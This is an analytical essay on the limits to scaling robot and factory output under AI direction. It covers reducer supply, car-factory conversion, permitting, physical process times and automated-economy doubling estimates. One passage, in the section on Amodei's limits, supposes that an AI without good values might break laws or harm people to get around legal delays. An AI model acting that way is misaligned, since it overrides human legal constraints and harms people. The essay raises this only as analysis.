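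The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes, called reducers. A small electric motor turns fast but with little force, while a knee has to move slowly and carry the robot's weight. A reducer with a ratio of 50 to 1 turns the joint once for every 50 turns of the motor and multiplies the turning force by almost 50. The gears must fit closely, because a tenth of a degree of slack in the shoulder lets a hand 70 centimetres from the joint shift by more than a millimetre.

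Humanoids use three types. Planetary reducers carry heavy loads in joints such as the hips, cycloidal reducers are common in elbows, and compact strain wave reducers fit into wrists and fingers. Dividing the world's annual output of each type by the number in one simple humanoid gives the most humanoids that it could supply:

| Reducer | World output a year | Number per humanoid | Humanoids a year |
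|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | 12 million | 12 | 1,000,000 |

Since each robot needs all three types, current supply limits production to 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the 2025 output. The actual limit is lower because makers of industrial arms and other machines also need reducers. Humanoid makers could reach it soon. They shipped 16,000 robots in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of 64,000 a year. If output doubles every six months, it would pass 500,000 a year in early 2028.

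More reducers would raise the limit only until other parts ran short. Today's supply of torque sensors and precise position sensors would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year. The supply of planetary roller screws, which move some limbs in a straight line, would be enough for 1.5 million. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful.

Dexterous hands would reduce the number of robots that can be built. Denain and Rivière say the current version of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) per hand. If most companies built such hands, each robot might need three times as many reducers, and the current supply of reducers would be enough for only about 170,000 robots a year. Many warehouse jobs don't require fingers, though, and better software can sometimes make up for a simple gripper.

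Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, reports that Tesla has installed most of a production line for a million Optimus robots a year. Elon Musk expects it to take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate. At six planetary reducers per robot, Tesla alone would then need six million reducers a year, twice the world's 2025 output. Besides finishing the assembly line, it will have to find new suppliers, make the reducers itself or design the robot to work without them.

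Reducer makers can expand more easily than chipmakers because their parts, though accurate to within micrometres, don't need a cleanroom. Chinese manufacturers are already investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. With a demand shock, they think it could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, however, finds that suppliers of many of the most critical parts are still at an early stage of large-scale production. The Californian company Figure claims that its suppliers can support 100,000 robots over four years, according to The Robot Report.

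### How many robots by the end of 2030

If the demand shock comes at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière estimate that factories could reach these annual rates three years later:

| Type | Clearly achievable | Ambitious but plausible | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

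The range for humanoids is lower than the 10 to 30 million a year from the wartime comparison, because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories and expanding the supply of reducers. Drone makers can respond sooner because they don't need specialised factories.

As with their factory building times, Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people, rather than AI systems, run the expansion. They also mostly leave out robots that build more robots. Their ranges are therefore estimates of what human institutions could do with very capable robots, and an AI-directed institution might do better.

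Making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year would still add little to the world's workforce. If output grew to that level from 200,000 a year at a constant percentage rate, factories would make about 4.5 to 7.5 million humanoids between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030. A robot that runs around the clock works about four times as many hours as a full-time worker. If the robots were also as fast as people, they would do the work of at most about 30 million workers, less than 1% of the world's total.

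Robot production would hardly limit a few favoured projects, however. About 2,000 robots working around the clock for two years could supply the 35 million hours of work needed to build a large chip plant. Factories made eight times that many humanoids in 2025. If the robots were good enough for the work, an institution with priority access to them could staff its most important construction sites long before robots transformed the whole economy.

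### Converting car factories

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, a 2025 essay, reaches a much higher figure: about a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, starts from the weight of the cars that factories already make:

90 million cars × 1,500 kg ÷ 80 kg per robot × 50% conversion efficiency ≈ 840 million robots a year

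Todd expects enough demand for the robots because prices should fall quickly. If each doubling of total output cuts costs by 20%, as it did for solar panels, ten doublings would bring a $100,000 robot down to about $10,000. A robot that runs day and night for three years would then cost about 40 cents an hour, before maintenance, electricity and computing. Todd presents all this as an order-of-magnitude estimate and notes that some parts, such as sensors, could run short. He says that without the car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled every year.

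Todd's figure is about 100 times the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range. The two extra years explain part of the difference, but help from AI doesn't, because both estimates leave it out. Todd guesses that such help could make the expansion two to ten times faster.

The largest differences between estimates come from how they convert car factories to robot production and whether they count the parts. Denain and Rivière find that car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, almost the same as their figure for humanoids. By that measure, a converted plant would make roughly one robot for every car it used to make, whereas Todd's calculation gives more than nine.

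| Limit | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Car industry converted by weight, at 50% efficiency | 840 million |
| Car industry converted by floor space | About 80 million |
| Reducers, after 30-fold growth in three years | 15 million |
| Reducers, after two more years at the same rate | About 145 million |

Floor space is probably the better guide, because a humanoid weighs a twentieth as much as a car but has dozens of precise joints to assemble and test. But the figure for humanoids is based on one small factory's target, and a larger factory might do several times better. The shortage of reducers is harder to dismiss, because making a billion humanoids a year would require six billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times what the world makes now. Robot output would also have to grow tenfold every year for five years, and even American tank output grew only 4.5-fold.

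Todd's estimate shows that the world has enough metalworking capacity for a very large number of robots. A billion a year within five years looks unlikely without new designs that use fewer or simpler gears, or a large speed-up from AI. But the car industry's floor space alone would allow tens of millions a year, well above the top of Denain and Rivière's range for 2030. Over a longer period, car factories could therefore add substantially to robot production.

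### From delivery to useful work

Production figures don't include the work of setting up a robot after it arrives. For an industrial arm, engineers choose or build a gripper, arrange how parts reach the robot, connect it to the other machines, program it, assess how it could hurt people, and test the whole line. This often takes months, and a factory that makes something different may have to repeat much of it.

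Industrial robot arms show how slowly companies can adopt a proven technology. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association. China installed 59% of them. The total in operation grew by 9%, or about 410,000, to five million, which implies that nearly a third of the new arms replaced old ones. IFR expects installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Its forecasts can be too low. A year earlier, IFR's *global robot demand in factories doubles over 10 years* had predicted 575,000 installations for 2025.

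After more than 60 years of industrial robots, factories worldwide have an average of 152 robots for every 10,000 employees. South Korea has 1,066, according to IFR (2026). It makes many cars and electronics, which suit robots well, while in many other factories fitting a robot arm into the line costs more than it saves. Robot production can't explain the gap, because any country can buy the same arms.

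General-purpose humanoids could remove some of this work because they can use tools, doors and workbenches made for people. Galbot, a Chinese company, launched a two-armed wheeled robot for heavy industrial work in January 2026 and announced in March that the robot had passed acceptance on a production line at the battery maker CATL (杨). Two months is fast, although the companies may have begun preparing before the launch.

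Larger deployments take longer. The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 humanoid robots from the American firm Apptronik into its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Figure says it can build one robot an hour, which would be enough to make 1,000 in six weeks if it ran around the clock.

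A delay of a few months between delivery and useful work matters most when production is growing fast. If it takes six months to put a robot to work and the number of robots doubles every six months, half of all robots are still waiting to start. The number of industrial arms doubles every eight years, so the same delay would leave about 4% of them waiting.

### Safety approval

Most industrial robot arms work behind fences, and a safety system cuts their power if someone opens the gate. Cutting power doesn't work well for a two-legged robot, which falls over and could land on someone. Engineers can give it wheels, keep it away from people or design it to sit down safely, but they have to show that the solution works every time.

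IFR lists safety standards among the main obstacles to humanoids, along with the costs of training and maintenance and a weak business case in industry (LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026)). AI could help write the safety case and simulate accidents, but a regulator or insurer would probably still want evidence from real robots. To complete a million hours of operation without a serious injury, 1,000 robots would need about six weeks and ten robots more than 11 years. Safety evidence accumulates faster as the fleet grows, but the first robots have to start work with little of it.

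### What humanoids did in factories by late 2026

Few humanoid robots do productive factory work. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use in 2025. Many of these went to research institutions or to companies that use them to generate training data, IFR secretary general Susanne Bieller told Reuters (*Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, 2026). Car makers, among the first industrial customers, were running trials with fewer than 100 robots per plant.

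The industrial share of humanoid shipments grew in 2026. According to Counterpoint, 13% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, about 4,000 robots in total. Factories probably installed about 300,000 conventional arms over the same period. The Chinese market leader, AgiBot, has groups of robots working on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. UBTech, which sells mainly to car and electronics makers, raised its 2026 delivery target for its industrial model to 5,000, from between 2,000 and 3,000 (杨). In the third quarter, however, most of the growth came from shops, theme parks and public spaces.

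IFR describes most current uses of these robots as specialised and often dependent on remote operation. Remote operation can keep the operator out of danger or let someone in another country do the job, but it saves little labour if each robot needs its own operator.

### Training data and reliability

Language models learned from text that people had already written. There is no comparable record of how much force a hand uses to push in a stiff cable, so robot companies have to collect such data themselves. Figure tested its robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. They completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). Once one robot has learned a skill, the company can copy it to all the others, so the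 data shortage could ease much faster than the shortage of reducers.

A 56% success rate is far too low for most jobs, but the robots may be closer to reliable work than they appear. If a task has 20 steps and the robot must get each one right, a 97% success rate per step gives 0.97^20, or 54%, for the whole task. To complete 99% of tasks, the robot would have to succeed at 99.95% of the steps, cutting its errors by a factor of 60. Even a 99% success rate can be too low in a factory. A robot that performs one operation a minute would fail about five times in an eight-hour shift, and each failure might stop the line until someone fixed the problem.

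The hardware also has to last. In 2025 Figure's previous model loaded sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina, and the company reported about 1,250 hours of operation. Todd's estimate of 40 cents an hour assumes a robot that runs for three years without a break, or more than 26,000 hours. Engineers can speed up wear tests by running joints faster or under heavier loads, but a new design may fail in ways that only show up after a year or two of normal use. A company that builds a million robots before such a fault appears may have to repair all of them.

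Repairs take labour too. Suppose a million robots run around the clock, each breaks down once every 200 hours, and a technician needs two hours to fix it. About 5,000 robots then fail every hour, which keeps 10,000 technicians busy at any moment. Covering all hours would take more than 40,000 technicians working normal weeks. If the robots ran ten times as long between failures, about 4,000 would be enough.

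## Which delays AI planning can shorten, and which are set by physical processes

What AI can do about a delay depends on what the project is waiting for. Delays in building and manufacturing have five main causes:

| Cause | Example | What ends the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | A grid operator has not finished its study | Analysis, design work or a corrected application |
| Poor coordination | Electricians wait for cable that someone ordered late | A better schedule and earlier orders |
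| Limited capacity | A turbine maker has sold its output until 2031 | More factories, suppliers or trained staff |
| Law and consent | A landowner refuses to let a power line through | A decision by the owner, an official, a court or a legislature |
| Physical processes | Concrete is still too weak to build on | Time, or a different method |

A single lead time can include several kinds of delay. A transformer buyer waits for drawings, then for a production slot at the factory, then for the insulation to dry. AI could greatly speed up the drawings but could hardly shorten the drying.

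### Permits, studies and design

Most field evidence on AI and missing information comes from permit offices. From March to October 2025, Seattle tested CivCheck, an AI tool that looks for errors in building plans before the applicant files them. The tool's vendor ran real applications for small housing projects through it, and city staff reviewed the same applications. According to the City of Seattle's *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?* (2026), CivCheck was 87% accurate in checking whether applications were complete and 92% accurate in checking designs against building codes.

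The city modelled the time savings instead of measuring them, and found that an accurate tool does not always save time. Applications often go through several rounds of corrections, each adding a month or more. An applicant skips a round only if the tool finds every correction staff would have requested. Suppose a plan has ten errors and the tool has a 90% chance of finding each one. It would find all ten only 35% of the time (0.9^10), so 65% of applicants with such plans would still go through the extra round.

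In Honolulu, faster reviews did not at first lead to faster permits. The city trained staff and changed its procedures, and the average code review for a home fell from six months or more at its peak to nine days. Yet *Speedier Reviews, Quicker Honolulu Building Permits?* (Jedra, 2025) reports that the median home permit issued in 2024 had taken 288 days, the longest on record. Some of the applications dated from when reviews were still slow, which would keep the median high for a while. But delays had also moved to other steps, such as stormwater review, and the slowest applications went through four to six rounds. One homeowner who had waited 400 days found that her architect had held the plans for 208 working days.

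Honolulu switched to new permit software in August 2025, and some applicants began using CivCheck. The local news site Civil Beat found that the median wait for a new building permit then fell from four months to two and a half, while the median for commercial buildings rose from 85 days to four months. These medians seem to leave out pending applications. Only 30% of applicants had a permit eight months after applying, up from 20% a year earlier, so most people waited longer than eight months in both years. The city also no longer counts much of the time that applicants spend on the preliminary check. The city says CivCheck cut that check from an expected 70 days to 32.5 in a trial with two dozen selected projects. That is a 54% reduction, although the city reported 71%, and Civil Beat could not verify the analysis.

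English councils are using an AI tool called Extract to turn old planning documents and maps into digital records. In early trials it took three minutes per document, compared with one or two hours by hand, according to The Construction Index. That would be a reduction of at least 95%. The government's later *Extract evaluation*, which tested the tool on 413 documents, found that it reduced the total time by only 40% to 55%, because staff had to check and correct the drafts that Extract produced in two minutes on average.

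Even a large time saving on one task may hardly shorten the lead time. In a trial in Cambridge, an AI tool summarised the responses to three public consultations in 16 minutes, a job that had taken staff 18.5 hours (MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026)). That saves about two working days, while the public normally gets at least four weeks to comment on such documents.

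A more ambitious British prototype gives planning officers a first assessment of applications for small home improvements. Eichler (2026) reports that it is meant to cut the average decision time from eight weeks to four. Trials with three councils began only in May 2026, and the national rollout planned from 2027 depends on their results (UK government's *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026)).

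Large American projects often need an environmental impact statement, which can run to hundreds of pages. *DraftNEPABench*, by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, tested AI agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 102 drafting tasks taken from published statements. OpenAI, which helped to design the test, says its 19 experts thought such agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to roughly 15% of drafting time. Nobody measured these savings at an agency. The agents ran on 2025 models, so current ones would probably save more. But drafting is only part of the work, and some other parts, such as surveys of nesting birds, have to wait for the right season.

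There is less public evidence on engineering design. At a conference of the Canadian research institute Amii, a speaker said that planning cable routes can delay a large building by months and that AI tools can reduce the delay, but gave no measurements. The grid study that originally took nearly two years and was repeated in ten days is still one of the few comparisons with a real baseline.

### Scheduling and idle time

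Most building sites are empty most of the time, because a crew that works 40 hours a week is there for only 24% of it. Work also stops while the builder waits for another trade or an inspector. Vernon's *Rapid Construction Techniques* describes a competition in the early 1980s in which workers built a standard timber-framed house that met the building code in under three hours, without prefabricated parts. A team from all the trades had planned the build for months, and many workers waited for their turn to work for a few minutes. Builders normally plan little and keep few workers idle, so 1,500 to 5,000 hours of work take six to 12 months.

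AI could make months of planning cheap, but the builder would still have to pay workers for time spent waiting. Vernon thinks robots could solve this, because one robot could switch from carpentry to plumbing. A hundred robots could supply 2,400 hours of work in a day, enough for a house towards the lower end of that range.

Measured gains from AI scheduling have so far been much smaller. *Integrated 4D/5D Digital-Twin Framework for Cost Estimation and Probabilistic Schedule Control* (2025) describes nine months of using an AI system for cost estimates and scheduling on a mid-rise building in Texas. Compared with conventional methods, estimators spent 43% fewer hours and overtime fell by 6%. The project finished on time, in 128 days, and used no more than 30% of the spare time in its schedule. The study covered only one building and had no similar one for comparison, so it is hard to tell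 how much of this was due to the system. Other studies have not tested their methods on a building site. *Simulation-Based Validation of an Integrated 4D/5D Digital-Twin Framework for Predictive Construction Control* (2025) relies on simulation, and *Bayesian-Monte Carlo Schedule Updating for Construction Digital Twins* (2026) tests its forecasts on artificial delays added to standard schedules.

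Software companies report larger effects. SmartPM, which sells scheduling software, analysed more than 120,000 schedule files and says that organisations using advanced analytics cut delays by as much as 60%, according to ForConstructionPros. That is the best case, and well-run companies may be more likely to buy such software. Only 24% of general contractors say their schedules match what is happening on site. An AI planner working from a wrong schedule will produce a wrong plan, so the first gain may come from cameras and delivery records that keep the schedule up to date.

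Some coordination delays are time spent waiting for a decision. In a survey of 1,728 professionals by the software company PlanRadar, nearly three quarters said approvals for changes during a project often came late, and one in four said this typically added a month (Construction Management). AI could prepare the decision within minutes, but the client would still have to make it.

### Queues, laws and consent

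AI can shorten an office's queue by doing some of its work. Honolulu's permit department had 76 of its 365 positions vacant, and doubling the number of plans a reviewer can check adds as much capacity as hiring another reviewer. The gain may not last if the next stage of review is no faster. When the department sped up its preliminary checks, the backlog moved to the staff who review plans against the building code, according to Route Fifty's *How tech sped up Honolulu's housing permits* (2025).

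For turbines and transformers, AI could help existing factories reduce scrap, but a much shorter queue requires new foundries and trained workers.

Legal delays vary widely from place to place. D'Amico, Soltas and Wang (2026), in *Where Is Housing Slow to Build, And Is It Getting Slower?*, compared permit records from 60 American cities between 2000 and 2025. From application to completion, a 20-unit apartment building takes an average of 4.6 years in coastal cities such as Los Angeles and New York, and two years in cities such as Phoenix and Raleigh. The paper attributes 30% to 43% of the difference between the slowest and fastest cities to permitting, which would be nine to 13 months of this 2.6-year gap. The other 18 to 22 months arise during construction, so building in the coastal cities would still take much longer even if permits were instant.

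Legislatures can shorten these delays without any AI. In late 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that includes permitting reform and sent it to the House (Kushner 2026, *Permitting reform bill benefits local housing, infrastructure projects, county group says*). AI can help a developer anticipate objections and find a route that upsets fewer people, but opponents can use AI too. If a detailed objection takes ten minutes to write instead of a week, officials will probably receive more of them.

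### Physical minimums and their substitutes

Some steps take a certain time even when everyone is ready. The durations below are typical values for common versions of each process.

| Process | Usual duration | Substitute | Duration with the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete reaches its design strength | 28 days | Fast-setting cement, or precast parts | Hours to a few days on site |
| A new furnace lining dries and heats up | Several days to two weeks | Bricks or blocks fired in advance | A few days |
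| Operators condition the catalyst in an ammonia plant | About a week | Catalyst that the supplier has already treated | One to three days |
| A new chip plant raises its yield | One to two years | A process copied from a mature plant | Several months to a year |
| Animal cells grow for a biological drug | 30 to 60 days | Bacteria or yeast, for simpler proteins | Days |
| A ship carries goods from China to the United States | Two to five weeks | Air freight | Days |

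Concrete hardens because cement reacts with water, forming crystals that bind the sand and gravel together. Ordinary concrete reaches roughly two thirds of its 28-day strength after a week, so builders rarely stop for the full four weeks. They leave props under a new floor and start on the next one. When even a few days matter, as on an airport runway, crews use special cements that make concrete strong enough for traffic within hours. Steel frames avoid most of the wait for concrete to harden. A factory can also cast concrete beams and walls while crews are still digging the foundations, so construction doesn't have to wait for those parts to harden.

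Furnaces for steel, glass and cement have heat-resistant linings. A lining cast from a wet mix contains water, and if workers heat it too fast, the steam can blow pieces off. If the lining is built from blocks fired in advance, only the joints need to dry. Coke ovens, which make fuel for blast furnaces, are an extreme case. They take two to three months to heat up because their silica bricks expand and would crack if the temperature rose unevenly. A steelmaker can avoid coke ovens by using natural gas or hydrogen to turn ore into iron, or by melting scrap.

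Fresh catalyst for an ammonia plant is iron oxide, which has to become metallic iron before it works. Operators convert it with hot hydrogen, and they do this slowly because the reaction produces water vapour, which damages the catalyst. A supplier can do most of this while crews are still building the plant.

Chip plants cannot yet replace their three-month trials with simulations, because the production steps affect one another in ways engineers do not fully understand. AI could choose better trials and find the cause of a defect sooner. Letting test wafers skip the queues would also shorten each trial. If a wafer spends a third of a 90-day cycle inside machines, a batch that never waits takes 30 days, and engineers can test 12 successive changes a year instead of four.

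When a product is made by living cells, production has to wait for the cells to multiply. A large production tank may need ten million times as many cells as the starting vial contains, or about 23 doublings. That takes 23 days for animal cells that double once a day and about 12 hours for bacteria that double every half hour. Bacteria already make some products, such as insulin, but they cannot correctly assemble many complex antibodies. Timber takes decades to grow, so to get more of it sooner, builders must draw on existing forests or use another material.

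Air freight works for most goods if the buyer can pay. A 300-tonne transformer is too heavy for any cargo plane in service, so the buyer would have to use several smaller units or find a factory nearby.

The minimum time for one method therefore need not limit the project, because another method may be faster. Substitutes can bring their own delays, since a precast factory may have a backlog and a regulator may want tests of a new cement. But chemical and transport delays are short compared with most lead times. A plant would lose 12 weeks if it had to wait for a five-week sea shipment, four weeks of concrete hardening, two weeks for a furnace lining and one week for a catalyst, one after another. Denain and Rivière's best case for a new factory in China is six to nine months, and most of that time goes into assembly and installation, which more workers, longer shifts or robots could speed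 up.

### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists five limits on what more intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the unpredictability of complex systems, constraints from humans, and the laws of physics. Missing data is why even the cleverest particle physicists cannot choose between theories without a bigger accelerator. In construction, unpredictability comes mostly from the weather, and no planner can tell three months ahead which days will be too windy for a crane.

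Amodei counts laws, habits and governments among the constraints from humans, and adds that an AI with good values would not want to break laws or harm people to get around them. An AI without such values might, so legal delays are less dependable than physical ones. Amodei does not list equipment queues separately, although they now account for more of the wait for a gas turbine than any physical process does.

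Amodei also thinks that some limits that look physical really come from a lack of ideas. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes, even though no experiment had to run that long. He thinks that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

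A critic replying to *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks cannot be sped up or avoided. The substitutes for concrete and catalysts support the critic's doubt, but engineers found and tested those substitutes over decades. A new one needs its own trials, some of which have to be run one after another.

### Steps that must follow one another

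Extra workers shorten a project only if they can work at the same time as the others. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the limit:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

Here s is the share of the work that must be done in sequence, and n is the number of workers who divide up the rest. If s is a fifth, ten workers finish 3.6 times as fast as one, and a thousand finish 5.0 times as fast. Adding more workers can't raise the speedup above five times.

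In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, makes a related argument about research. A company that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output by building a second factory like the first. But two research teams that do the same work produce only one useful result. In standard growth models, research can nevertheless go as fast as one likes, given enough researchers.

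Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory produce each robot more quickly or cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, make the changes and test them, probably several times over. Effective research is therefore limited by research effort or by the technology for dividing up that effort and combining the results, whichever is scarcer. An accurate simulator of the production line would be one such technology, because it would let engineers test many changes at once.

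The effect of automating research could then depend on how quickly methods for working in parallel improve. If they improve as fast as the effective number of researchers grows, progress accelerates as the standard models predict. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but less. If they only keep up with ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

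Trammell does not think this is a fixed physical limit, because better tools, including better robots, would make later redesigns faster. AI researchers may also be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can share the same knowledge from the start. Hardly anyone has measured how strong the effect is. The general point applies well to construction. A thousand planners can prepare a hundred factories at once, but each factory must still complete its own sequence of steps before it opens. Large numbers of AI workers therefore do more to increase how much a society builds than to shorten the wait for the first plant.

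### Whether AI direction could raise output tenfold

Forethought estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold before robots replace manual workers. In this stage, AI systems would direct human workers and coordinate them across whole industries. The estimate is the product of three factors (2 × 3 × 2 = 12), rounded to about 10.

The factor of 2 for more productive workers comes from studies in which the best worker in a firm produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one. Good instructions could probably close part of that gap, but some of it comes from strength, dexterity and practice, and workers on an assembly line can't go faster than the line.

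Better-run organisations contribute the factor of 3, because top firms are about three times as productive as the average. This is the weakest of the three factors, because top firms also tend to have better machines and better workers, and the first factor already counts the workers. In a typical American manufacturing industry, plants at the 90th percentile get only about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Differences in management, research, computing and education explain about a third of the spread between plants. If AI closed only that third of the gap, output would rise by around 15%.

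The last factor of 2 assumes that people who lose desk jobs to AI take up manual work. Rich countries have enough of these people, but the new workers would need tools and machines, and a chip plant with twice as many staff would make hardly any more chips.

All three factors leave out the supply of machines. Economists often approximate output as

output = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

where A is efficiency, K is the stock of buildings and machines, and L is effective labour. If K stays the same, quadrupling labour multiplies output by only 4^0.6, or 2.3.

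| | Forethought's factors | More cautious factors |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.5 |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | 1.15 to 1.5 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 2 |
| All three multiplied | 12 | 3.5 to 4.5 |
| With the same buildings and machines | 6.9 | 2.2 to 2.9 |

Doubling or tripling output would still equal several decades of normal growth. The cautious figures could be too low, because AI might direct people better than any manager does today, as Forethought points out. A tenfold rise would probably require many more machines, which factories would need time to make.

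An engineer who develops AI systems for an American chip plant expects far less. The engineer estimates that if AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed, world chip output would grow by 8.4% to 9.1% a year over the next two or three years, instead of 7%. Output of advanced chips would grow by 16.8% to 18.2% a year, instead of 14%. After three years, total output would be only 4% to 6% higher than without the AI. Capable humanoid robots would hardly change this, because machines already do nearly everything in a modern chip plant except maintenance and repairs. The limits are the supply of lithography machines, the construction of new plants and the three-month wait for each trial.

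The engineer calls the 20% to 30% increase in growth a guess, and the 7% baseline covers all chips, including cheap ones. The supply of AI chips can grow much faster for a few years because manufacturers can shift capacity from other products, as TSMC is already doing. Still, the estimate fits what is known about these plants better than a tenfold rise would. Forethought's figure covers the whole economy and has no deadline, so the two estimates do not directly contradict each other. Having AI direct the work probably helps most on building sites, where people and machines are often idle, and least in chip plants, where expensive machines already run day and night.

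### How far each delay could shrink

The minimums below assume known methods and no wait behind other customers. They are rough, and several rest on a single fast project.

| Delay | Typical length | Part open to planning | Likely minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building permit for a home | Months to more than a year in slow cities | Most of it, if applications are complete and staff keep up | Days, plus any legal notice period |
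| Grid connection studies | About two years at PJM | Most of the analysis, but not the developers' time to decide | A few months |
| Long-distance power line | Five to 20 years | Routes and applications, but not consent | Two to three years of construction |
| House | Six to 12 months | Nearly all of it | Hours to days |
| Ordinary factory | 10 to 12 months in China, two years or more in most Western countries | Permits, late parts and idle time | Six to nine months |
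| Data centre that already has power | 12 to 18 months | Late deliveries and slow installation | Four months in an existing building, about ten on bare ground |
| Large transformer | About two and a half years | Design and supplier approval; the queue only for favoured buyers | About five months |
| Large gas turbine, to delivery | Almost five years | The queue, for favoured buyers | About 14 months |
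| Chip plant, to full output | Three to five years | Permits, site preparation and the choice of trials | Two to three years |

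## How construction delays limit the growth of a fully automated economy

A company that opens a second factory today needs people to work in it, and the population grows slowly. If machines did all the work, factories could produce the workers too, and every new factory would help to build more. Physical output would then grow exponentially. Its doubling time would depend on how fast machines and buildings can produce more of themselves, and on the construction lag, the delay between investing output in a new factory and getting anything from it.

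### Forethought's estimate of about a year

In Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. They assume today's physical technology and plenty of AI systems to run it, and they reach the figure in two ways.

One way to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow is to compare the value of manufacturers' buildings and machines with the value they add each year. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using buildings and machines worth $5.4 trillion. If they made only more buildings and machines, they would take about two years to match the value of those they already had.

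Forethought gives manufacturing value added and capital in billions instead of trillions, which must be an error. NAM, an American manufacturers' association, puts value added at $2.8 trillion to $2.9 trillion a year in the second half of 2022 in *Manufacturing Real GDP Grew in Q4 2022* (2023). The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Value Added by Industry* (2026) gives $2.28 trillion for all of 2022, in 2017 prices. Hotels and other accommodation alone held $579 billion of capital in 2022, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, so all of manufacturing cannot have held only $5.4 billion. The error does not affect the result, because both amounts are too small by the same factor.

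Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year doubling time. They treat construction time as a small problem, because even very ambitious factories can be built in less than a year. The calculation also ignores labour, which makes up very roughly half of the cost. They expect the gain from running the factories day and night to outweigh this, and think better direction by AI could make the doubling two to four times faster.

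Two years is the time capital takes to pay for itself, and compounding makes the doubling time shorter. Capital that produces 48% of its own value each year doubles in 0.69 ÷ 0.48 = 1.4 years if new machines start work immediately, or in 1.8 years if a tenth of the stock also wears out each year. A more serious problem is that the calculation leaves out the power plants, mines and railways that factories rely on, which would also have to double.

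The other method, which Davidson and Hadshar trust less than the first, estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But today's price includes only a small share of the robot factory's cost, because the owner can spread it over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots had to double every year, most of the factories would be new, and the factory cost per robot would rise about tenfold. Building factories in weeks would also be extremely expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about one because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price.

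The paper gives two estimates of the doubling time that are not entirely consistent: around a year in the main text, and "a few years, rather than months or decades" at the end of the appendix. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

### Binder's model of an economy that builds itself

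*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, includes the power plants and mines. The paper, the first in a series, uses input-output tables, in which government statisticians record what each industry buys from every other. The tables show, for example, how much aluminium aircraft makers buy and how much electricity aluminium smelters buy. Binder takes the American tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries, and adds data on the buildings and machines each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

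The calculation is easiest to follow with a single industry and invented numbers. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 55 cents of materials and parts, and another 5 cents replaces worn-out machines. That leaves 40 cents for new capital. If it takes 50 cents of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, then

growth rate = 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8 a year

With 398 industries, the same balance has to hold for steel, concrete, lathes and everything else at once:

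x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of each industry's output. For each dollar of output, A gives the materials and parts an industry uses, D the worn-out capital it replaces, and B the capital it needs. Nobody consumes or exports anything, so the remaining output becomes new capital. In the 1930s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find g, the highest rate at which such an economy can keep growing.

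Binder assumes full automation but no other new technology, so every industry keeps its 2017 methods except that robots and computers replace the workers. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people because it works around the clock. If its work is worth $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in six weeks. The whole economy takes much longer to double because robots make up only 1.4% of its output. Most output is buildings, machinery, metal and other goods that take far more capital to make.

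| How long plants run | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (years) |
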